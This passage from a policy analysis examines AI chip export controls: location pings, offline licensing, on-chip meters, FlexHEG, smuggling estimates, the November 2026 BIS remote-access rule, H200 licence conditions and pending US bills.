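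CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) made an early case for this approach. Few countries take part in making the most advanced chips, so a small group of allies could require such features in all of them. Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip features to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS hoped that these features would let the United States replace some broad export bans with narrower rules about particular users and uses. This would require chips to reveal something about their users or their work, and the main proposals differ a lot in how much the chips could reveal.

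### Timing a reply

Location verification checks only where a chip is. Each data-centre chip, such as the H100, contains a secret key that identifies it. A landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

A signal to a chip d kilometres away has to travel at least 2d kilometres there and back. At a speed of v kilometres a second this takes at least 2d/v seconds, so a measured time of t seconds sets a limit:

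distance ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal travels in both directions. Radio signals travel about 1.5 times as fast, so a cautious regulator would allow for 1,500 kilometres.

Suppose the chip should be in southern Malaysia, close to a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from the landmark, so a 10-millisecond reply, which puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, rules out China. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, and the check can't rule out China even if the chip is in Malaysia and the connection is just slow. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there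 would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists accuracy around countries under export controls as an open question and suggests that satellite links might help near borders.

Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could assume a chip is somewhere prohibited when its reply is slow, though this would flag some honest owners with poor connections. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. Some systems convert the delay into a likely distance, using typical internet speeds. This is more precise, but an unusually fast connection can then make a chip look closer than it is, which cannot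 happen with a limit based on the speed of light.

All of this depends on the key never leaving the chip, because the server can confirm only that something holding the key has replied. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

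Location checks are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the price of 500 H100s. The two estimates seem to differ mainly in the size of the network. The cheaper one assumed several dozen servers, according to Ansari, while Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a range of 100 to 500, at about $25,000 a year each.

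But a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its replies to location checks would look the same in both cases. Chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese developer would also pass every check.

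The method has gaps even for location. A chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so Avellar and Grunewald warn that the checks would miss diversion on the way to the data centre. With a chip registry, officials could at least notice that a chip due in Malaysia had never responded. The checks would also have to accommodate data centres that owners keep off the internet for security.

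### Pings or inspectors

An inspector who visits a data centre can also establish whether the chips are there. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in a 2026 study for CSET, which Feldgoise explains in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. They considered five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, for which the owner sends in selected chips
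- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, by GPS, by the networks a chip connects to, or by the time it takes to answer a ping (the exchange with a landmark server described above)

The study assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS, for example, is easy to fake, and its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer.

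Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The likely reason is that a landmark network costs about the same however often it checks, while every inspection needs staff, travel and access to the building. At $12.5 million a year, a network that covered a million exported chips would cost $12.50 a chip. If one visit cost $25,000 (an invented figure), the same money would pay for 500 visits, and each would show only where some chips were on that day. The ranking is unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of numbers, since it was tested in ten million scenarios. But the scenarios are weaker evidence about any assumptions they share, such as how smugglers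 would adapt to being pinged.

Avellar and Grunewald are more favourable to mail-in inspections. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted a tenth of its chips, a random request for 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so losing a few briefly should not disrupt them much. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, as they do for pings and physical inspections, but accept that embassy staff would have to learn to recognise fakes.

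Fake servers can also fool visiting inspectors who only read labels. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone. Such a replica would fail a check that required it to sign a random number.

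CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. A missed ping gives BIS a reason to investigate, and an inspector can find out whether the chip is missing or has just broken down. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls built into chips can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Pings cannot, because they only produce leads that people at BIS must follow up.

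### Licences that run out

A location check cannot stop anyone from using a diverted chip. Offline licensing could. Under this proposal a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence, a file that the chip itself reads and that has nothing to do with an export licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. A regulator or manufacturer signs a licence for one particular chip and a set amount of computation.
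2. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence carries its own device number, and rejects any licence older than the last one it used.
3. A meter in the chip counts the work it does.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence.

A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 100,000 such licences. In a RAND proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a smuggler would need 100 chips to do the work of one licensed chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors, which suggests that the basic method is commercially practical.

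The issuer learns how much work each chip has done, but not what kind. Licensing could still provide more context than a sale does, because at every renewal the issuer can ask who has the chip and what it is used for. Owners could lie, as customers can lie to a compute provider, but the issuer could refuse the next licence if it found out. Smaller allowances would let the issuer cut off a diverted chip sooner, but they would require more renewals, and an outage at the issuer would stop honest data centres sooner.

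### Counting inside the chip

A licence depends on a trustworthy meter, which would be useful to regulators even on its own. If the chip signed its meter readings with a key that the owner could not extract, a regulator could trust them even when a company runs its own machines.

A mechanism built into a chip could measure arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). O'Gara and colleagues cite the researcher James Petrie's argument for using clock cycles, which are easy to count, relatively hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the number of operations. Traffic between chips gives more context, because heavy traffic suggests that the chips are working on one large model. With several signed readings, a regulator could classify workloads on chips that no provider operates.

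Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have, but their designers meant them for debugging, not for use against the chip's owner. Petrie's alternative spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for adequate protection. The third option puts the meter in a separate, protected processor.

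To measure a training run using meters on individual chips, a regulator would also have to know which chips took part. Otherwise, a company could report readings from only 20,000 of its 30,000 meters. Even a perfect count would not show what the model was for.

### A processor that watches the chip

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between an AI chip and everything the chip connects to. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and some of the chip's internal state. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the guarantee processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements, and could also disable the AI chip permanently.

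The enclosure and the guarantee processor work independently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that it may sometimes be important for different parties to design and make them. Two governments that distrust each other might prefer this, since neither would have to rely on a device the other had built alone. The first paper also calls for the guarantee processor to be open-source, so outsiders could check it for hidden functions.

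FlexHEG could reveal much more about use than a meter could. According to Ansari, it could support signed statements about how much compute a training run used, which data went into it and how the developer deployed the model. It could also account for all of a chip's computation, which would help a developer prove that it had not done something. Enforcing rules is optional in the design. A guarantee processor might do no more than sign statements that the owner chooses to make, or it might block work that breaks a rule.

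The guarantee processor would examine data locally and could release only the agreed statement, so a regulator would not need to see the model or the training data. But the processor can check only what someone has written as a precise rule, such as whether a run used more than 10²⁶ FLOP or whether the training data included any file on a given list. It cannot check whether a biology model is for vaccines, because that depends on what people later do with the model.

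No one has yet shown how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor. Ansari also points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. FlexHEG's designers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules.

### Three tiers of adversary

How secure any of these mechanisms must be depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

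- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in software, and techniques that already exist could in principle stop them.
- Well-resourced groups outside government, working where the authorities leave them alone, could also attack selected chips physically.
- States have specialised laboratories that could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip. Doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible, so Ansari worries more about a state interfering with a whole production run before the chips leave the factory.

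Ansari concludes that the protection does not have to be perfect. For the first two tiers, evasion should cost more than compliance. Evasion by states should leave evidence that somebody can find later.

The second standard, tamper evidence, works only if someone can inspect the chips. CNAS, which classifies situations by how much an adversary minds being caught, thinks tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional inspections are possible. A government that has agreed to inspections has a reason not to tamper, but a customer buying smuggled chips in China expects no American inspector, so evidence of tampering would not be a deterrent. Export control therefore needs chips that resist tampering, or at least stop working when tampered with. Current chips are not ready for this. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features, which Nvidia designed for clouds where customers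 share machines, do not protect the chip from physical attack.

### How fast a mandate would spread

A mandate for new chips does nothing about the old ones. If installed computing power doubles every T months, a starting stock S grows to S × 2^(t/T) after t months. If nobody retires any chips, the original stock S is still there and has no mechanism, so its share of the total is 2^(−t/T). Everything else is new:

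covered share = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

| Installed compute doubles every | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 12 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |

With a doubling time of 12 months, coverage would reach 90 per cent in about 40 months. These figures assume that every new chip has the mechanism. If a tenth of new computing power came from designers outside the mandate, coverage could never exceed 90 per cent. Coverage would rise faster if owners retired old chips or installed a firmware update that added the mechanism to them.

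The share also doesn't show how much computing power remains uncovered. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five leading laboratories had about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, none of them subject to such a mandate. That is enough for about 200 clusters that could each finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. If computing power grew elsewhere, this stock would become a smaller share of the total but would be just as useful to someone evading the controls.

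The later a mandate begins, the more compute it leaves uncovered. If the stock of compute doubles every 12 months, a mandate that began four years from now would leave 16 times as much uncovered as one that began today. O'Gara and colleagues therefore favour mechanisms that can work on existing chips over those that need a new design.

### Six months or several years

Published estimates of how long these mechanisms would take vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives one of the longer estimates for pings.

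| Source | Mechanism | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | Firmware for location checks | As little as 6 months |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Ping-based checks for export control | About 1 year |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Ping-based tracking | 2 to 4 years, or under 1 year if chips already have FlexHEG |
| CNAS | Hardened security module for licences and signed statements | 18 months to 4 years of development |

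Much of the disagreement is about security. Nvidia could add a location check to existing chips by updating their firmware, but an owner might try to reinstall an older version without the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, and that new chips may therefore be needed. The shorter estimates make sense if the checks only need to catch unprepared smugglers, and the longer ones if they must withstand a government that has prepared for them.

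Some critics quoted by Transformer say that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That is a good argument against rushing FlexHEG or new security modules, but a firmware update does not need a new architecture. CNAS's estimate, which Ansari also uses, covers only development. If development took four years and coverage then grew at the 12-month rate, the mechanism would take more than seven years in total to reach 90 per cent of computing power.

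### What the industry says it can build

The US chip industry doubts that even location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require these checks for exported AI chips. The association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. In November 2026 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, described technical discussions with the company to MIT Technology Review. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for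 confirmation. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in chip tracking being feasible.

Other evidence supports Foster's account of the technology. Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary ping-based check on H100s. Nvidia has announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a chip. Avellar and Grunewald write that the company has since confirmed it is developing location checks based on signal delay.

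Nvidia and the association may be answering different questions. A company may be able to build a check without knowing how often it would fail across millions of chips or how well it would resist smugglers. In 2025 the association and other trade groups had asked for a technical feasibility review before any mandate, which would help to answer both questions. But the H100 demonstration worked, so "potentially infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the basic technique.

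Fleet Intelligence would not settle the matter, because customers install it themselves. A smuggler has no reason to do so.

### Backdoors and foreign control

Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the tracking proposals. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and that both are bad ideas. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages.

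The supporters are mostly right about location checks. A chip that signs a random number discloses its identity and its rough distance from a server, but the exchange lets nobody read its data or turn it off. The firmware would still add some code that attackers could try to exploit, though this is a smaller risk than a deliberate backdoor.

With offline licensing, the issuer can disable chips by withholding licences, which makes it a kill switch even if the issuer never sees any data. A guarantee processor that can read everything entering and leaving a chip would be an even more attractive target for attackers, and Ball's warning about flaws in every advanced chip applies most strongly to it. CNAS argues that these mechanisms don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors, since the owner would know about them and the signed statements could reveal very little. That argument addresses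 the fear of spying better than the fear that an issuer could disable the chips.

Foreign buyers have reason to take the second fear seriously, because American politicians have proposed such a power. In May 2025, Foster planned a bill to track the location of chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. In November 2026, Foster said that a stricter bill, planned for the new year, would require licences to operate advanced chips. A country that builds its hospitals or armed forces around such chips would depend on continued US approval. Ansari calls the power to disable chips remotely a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

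Most buyers would probably accept a location check, since those who object have few other suppliers for now. But a harsh mandate could drive them to Huawei once it has chips to spare. Governments could offer something in return. CNAS suggests that the United States promise easier access to export markets for chips with approved security features. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location checks could spare countries that are neither allies nor adversaries wider export bans.

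FlexHEG's designers have also proposed requiring several governments to approve operating licences, but no one has worked out such a system in detail. If every government had to approve, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, outvoted countries would still depend on the others for permission to use chips they had paid for.

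## Which placement suits export control?

To enforce an export control, officials need to know who is using a chip much more than what it is computing. The control has failed if a forbidden company trains even a harmless model on a controlled chip, while dangerous models trained by permitted companies are a matter for other laws. Until November 2026, the United States relied almost entirely on checking the buyer at the time of sale.

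### What controls on sales achieved

Those checks have kept a lot of computing power out of China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies had been free to buy a fifth of them, they would have gained 4.6 million. Huawei's output for 2026 is 880,000 on paper, and the highest smuggling estimate below comes to about 1.2 million H100s, probably over several years. Together, these are less than half of what one year of open trade might have supplied. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and China also gets chips from other domestic designers and from licensed imports, but the gap is large enough that some error in these figures would not close it.

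### How many chips did smugglers move?

Estimates of smuggling rely on indirect evidence. Court cases and resellers' offers show that some chips got through, but they give only a minimum. Analysts can also compare the chips exported to a country with the chips its data centres appear to hold. Suppose sellers ship 500,000 chips to a country, and analysts find data centres holding 300,000, give or take 20 per cent. The number missing is then between 140,000 and 260,000, or 200,000 give or take 30 per cent, and some of those chips may be in a warehouse until a building is ready.

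In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. A later estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is over 450,000. If both estimates are right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025. But some of the increase may reflect better evidence, because analysts had more cases to work from by then.

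*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), presents data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 1.25 kilowatts for each H100 before cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. If the figure includes cooling and other overheads of 30 per cent, the number falls to about 900,000. Newer chips draw more power each, which would lower the count further but raise the computing power. The estimate is still well above 450,000, though it may cover more years.

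The largest prosecution, the Super Micro case, suggests that much of the trade moves in big orders. The accused allegedly used dummy servers to fool inspectors, and prosecutors say the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers. At $25,000 a chip, that sum would buy 100,000 H100s, although the real number must be lower because a server contains other expensive parts. If most of the servers reached China, this one alleged scheme could account for a tenth or more of the 450,000.

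Investigators can therefore greatly reduce smuggling by stopping a few large schemes, which helps controls on sales. But the three accused had links to the server maker, one of the companies that were supposed to screen buyers. Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers deals mainly with firms that have too little reason to refuse a wrongdoer, and better screening rules don't help much if people inside the firm are working with the wrongdoer.

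### Foreign subsidiaries

Some chips may have reached Chinese companies abroad because the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left sellers unsure which licences they still needed. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traced the licence requirement for such subsidiaries to the 2023 rule, so on its reading any such sales were illegal all along. But exporters have to act on what they believe the rules to be, and BIS left some doubt about the requirement for a year.

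### Renting was legal

American export law did not stop a foreign data centre from renting a Chinese company the same chips that nobody could legally ship to it. In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

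INF Tech, the Shanghai company that Tan discusses, got access to 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia this way. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a deal for about 15,000 through a data-centre operator in Japan. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 85 days.

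These two deals are small compared with the smuggling estimates, but nobody has published a reliable total for rented compute. Renting also has advantages for the customer. It is legal, the chips come with power and technical support, and a lab can have thousands of them in one place, whereas smuggled chips may end up scattered among many buyers.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted against renting in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. (An interim final rule has legal force while the public is still commenting on it.) The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order requires the term. It adds controls at three points in the supply chain:

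| Provision | Who may need a licence | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres serving companies with Chinese headquarters or parents | Chip supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator | First sale and compute providers |
| Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exporter or reseller | First sale and distribution |
| Advanced chips for designers in certain countries | Foundry or packaging company | Fabrication and packaging |

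A fourth provision formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

#### Data centres

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence for a chip if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group contains the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, says the rule treats remote access as an export, which describes the effect fairly well, although legally the licence is for the chip.

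If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the licence. BIS treats the new use as a transfer even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign products with little American content is also unavailable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a server abroad. The provision thus uses upstream control over chips to impose a duty on downstream firms.

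"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Wiley and Morrison Foerster. TPP is the score that BIS has used for individual chips since 2022, here added up over all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie used nearly the same conversion for the Diffusion Rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. For Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, the limit is about 330 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are nearly seven times that limit and Tencent's 15,000 are about 45 times, so both deals would now need a licence.

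A customer who stayed at the limit would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run the size of Marin's, 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take a little over three months. The threshold therefore restricts frontier training but still lets Chinese companies rent enough compute to fine-tune models, serve modest numbers of users or train a model well behind the frontier.

Splitting the work is the obvious way around the limit, which applies to each data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Tencent could replace its 15,000 chips by renting just under the limit at about 45 unconnected data centres. For inference, this would be only a nuisance. For training, Tencent would have to exchange updates between the sites, and it is unclear whether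 a customer's own software would make the data centres "linked" when their operators have no connection and might not even know about each other. AIAIAI.FYI reports a prediction by SemiAnalysis that Chinese labs may train at home and run their models abroad, which fits this difference.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. To apply this exemption, BIS has to consider what the chips compute as well as who uses them. A Chinese social media company could use the same chips to recommend videos and train language models. The provider would have to trust the customer's description or monitor the work, and a classifier may be less reliable at distinguishing between kinds of AI model than between training and inference.

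Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a provider that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about whether past arrangements were legal can be contested, so some operators may go to court instead of seeking a licence.

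The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. A Chinese company that is refused computing power in Malaysia might still be able to rent it in Virginia. The proposed requirement for American providers to identify their foreign customers never took effect.

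#### Five countries

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report on the transactions. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

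Like other controls on sales, this one uses destination as a crude proxy for the risk of smuggling. A Thai university has to apply for a licence because another buyer in Thailand might be a smuggler. The exemption also relies on a proxy, because it assumes that Amazon or Microsoft will be more careful with chips than a local company. They probably will be, since they have more to lose if they upset the US government, but BIS still needs the data-centre provision to find out who rents the chips.

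BIS is also threatening governments that tolerate evasion. Under the rule, the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status for their countries in the US export control system. This could make local officials more willing to investigate their own data centres, but it also makes the provision look less cooperative.

#### Foundries and packaging firms

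The rule makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. They previously had three ways to do so, involving approved designers, approved packaging companies and authorised designers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). They can no longer use some of these when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips.

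This provision addresses the Sophgo problem, in which a designer fronts for somebody else, and extends the closer scrutiny to designers in the five new countries. It does not address renting. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting their own designs made abroad, which would otherwise become more attractive as Nvidia's chips become harder to buy or rent.

### Early effects

Companies first reacted by refusing to serve anyone who might cause trouble. Nvidia warned customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI relays reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks.

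The rule requires licences for these countries, so a complete halt goes further than the law. The halt may last only until companies work out how to apply. It also shows how a duty on providers can turn back into a control on sales. Nvidia cannot be sure what each data centre's customers will do, but it can refuse to sell to the data centre. If the halt lasts, South-East Asian companies with no Chinese customers will lose most. The rule will also lose the main advantage of working through providers, which is that they can tell customers apart.

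### The checks on H200 licences

Ten months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell chips score too high. Earlier thresholds had not covered memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 so useful for inference.

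To get this more lenient review, an exporter has to deal with much more than the chip:

- It must obtain a description of how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers and keep out military, intelligence and weapons users, and pass this on to BIS.
- If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or with parents there.
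- A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees. Nor may it give forbidden users remote access to those models.
- The buyer's physical security has to be described in the application.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The total computing power of a product shipped to China also may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China, equivalent to 57 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them.

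The conditions are meant to give an exporter the kind of knowledge about users that a provider has about its customers. As written, they are stronger than the old rules, which had no requirements about remote users. But the exporter depends on a Chinese company for nearly all the information, and the Chinese government can demand that company's cooperation. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can easily confirm the laboratory tests and the American sales figures, but confirming who logs in to a data centre in Shenzhen is much harder, partly because the Chinese military would presumably hide its identity when applying for access.

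The volume limit is the most reliable condition because BIS can check it without China's help. It is probably worth more than all the customer checks to a government worried about China's total computing power. BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one carefully, although each could cover a very large shipment.

The January and November rules together treat similar transactions quite differently:

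| What a Chinese company wants | BIS's policy |
|---|---|
| H200s from the United States for a data centre in China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200s for its own subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of refusal |
| More than 12 million TPP rented from one foreign data centre | Case by case |
| Less than that, rented from a foreign data centre | No licence under the data-centre provision |

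A company can hope to put H200s in China but not in its own building in Malaysia, which makes little sense if the purpose is to know who uses the chips. American officials could visit the Malaysian building more easily, and a Malaysian court could order the chips seized. Direct exports from the United States let BIS test the chips and count them against the limit, but BIS could require the same for chips going to Malaysia.

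The repeal of the Diffusion Rule adds another inconsistency. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removes the export classification for model weights. A Chinese company that legally trains a model on rented chips abroad can therefore copy the weights home without breaking that control. The conditions for H200s in China, however, restrict what a company renting out those chips can do with the weights.

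### Two bills in Congress

Congress has considered legislation for both of the main gaps, chips that move after the sale and chips that people use from a distance.

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or had been tampered with. The department would also study whether to require further security features. The bill was still pending in November 2026. It would probably help most against schemes that use dummy servers, as in the Super Micro case. It would not have affected INF Tech or Tencent, whose chips were where the sellers said they were.

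The Remote Access Security Act would address the renting of chips by amending the main export control law to let the Commerce Department control remote access to a chip as well as its export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it among pending legislation in December.

Even with the November rule in place, the second bill would give BIS firmer legal ground. BIS had said since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules, and Wiley reads the November rule as narrowing that position without entirely reversing it. An operator could argue in court that BIS has stretched the word "transfer" to cover chips that never changed hands. A statute that named remote access would end that argument. It could also give BIS a way to regulate Chinese companies' use of data centres inside the United States. A later administration could withdraw the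 November rule as easily as this one dropped the Diffusion Rule, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

### Should cloud access stay open?

Some people who support strict controls on chip sales would still let Chinese companies rent chips, partly because rentals can provide intelligence. A Chinese lab that trains on rented chips has to show a foreign provider its billing details, how much compute it uses and roughly when. If the lab trains on smuggled chips in China, American officials may learn nothing until it releases a model.

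The argument is sound but incomplete, because unregulated renting does not give Washington the intelligence. Even American providers had no binding duty in mid-2026 to tell the government about their customers, and a Malaysian or Japanese provider has even less reason to do so. Washington would have to ask for the information. It could do so at least once by requiring a licence for each large rental, and BIS could make regular reports a condition of the licence. The intelligence argument therefore supports licensing large rentals and approving many of them.

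The second reason is leverage. If Chinese companies come to depend on rented American chips, the United States can threaten to cut them off in a crisis. But the threat weakens each time a customer finishes training a model, because the customer keeps the weights. It works best against companies that need compute every day to serve users, and less well against a lab that rents 34,000 H100-equivalents for three months and leaves. Chinese companies that expect a cut-off will rent what they can while buying from Huawei, much as Huawei stockpiled memory before the HBM rule.

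The commercial argument is that refusing Chinese customers gives the market to Chinese suppliers. Like Tan's warning about the cost of vetting, this matters more for later years, when Huawei may have chips to spare. For now, scarce packaging limits Nvidia's production, and chips that don't go to Malaysia will probably go to other buyers. The $12.58 billion is therefore mostly a loss to particular data centres and lenders, not to American chipmakers.

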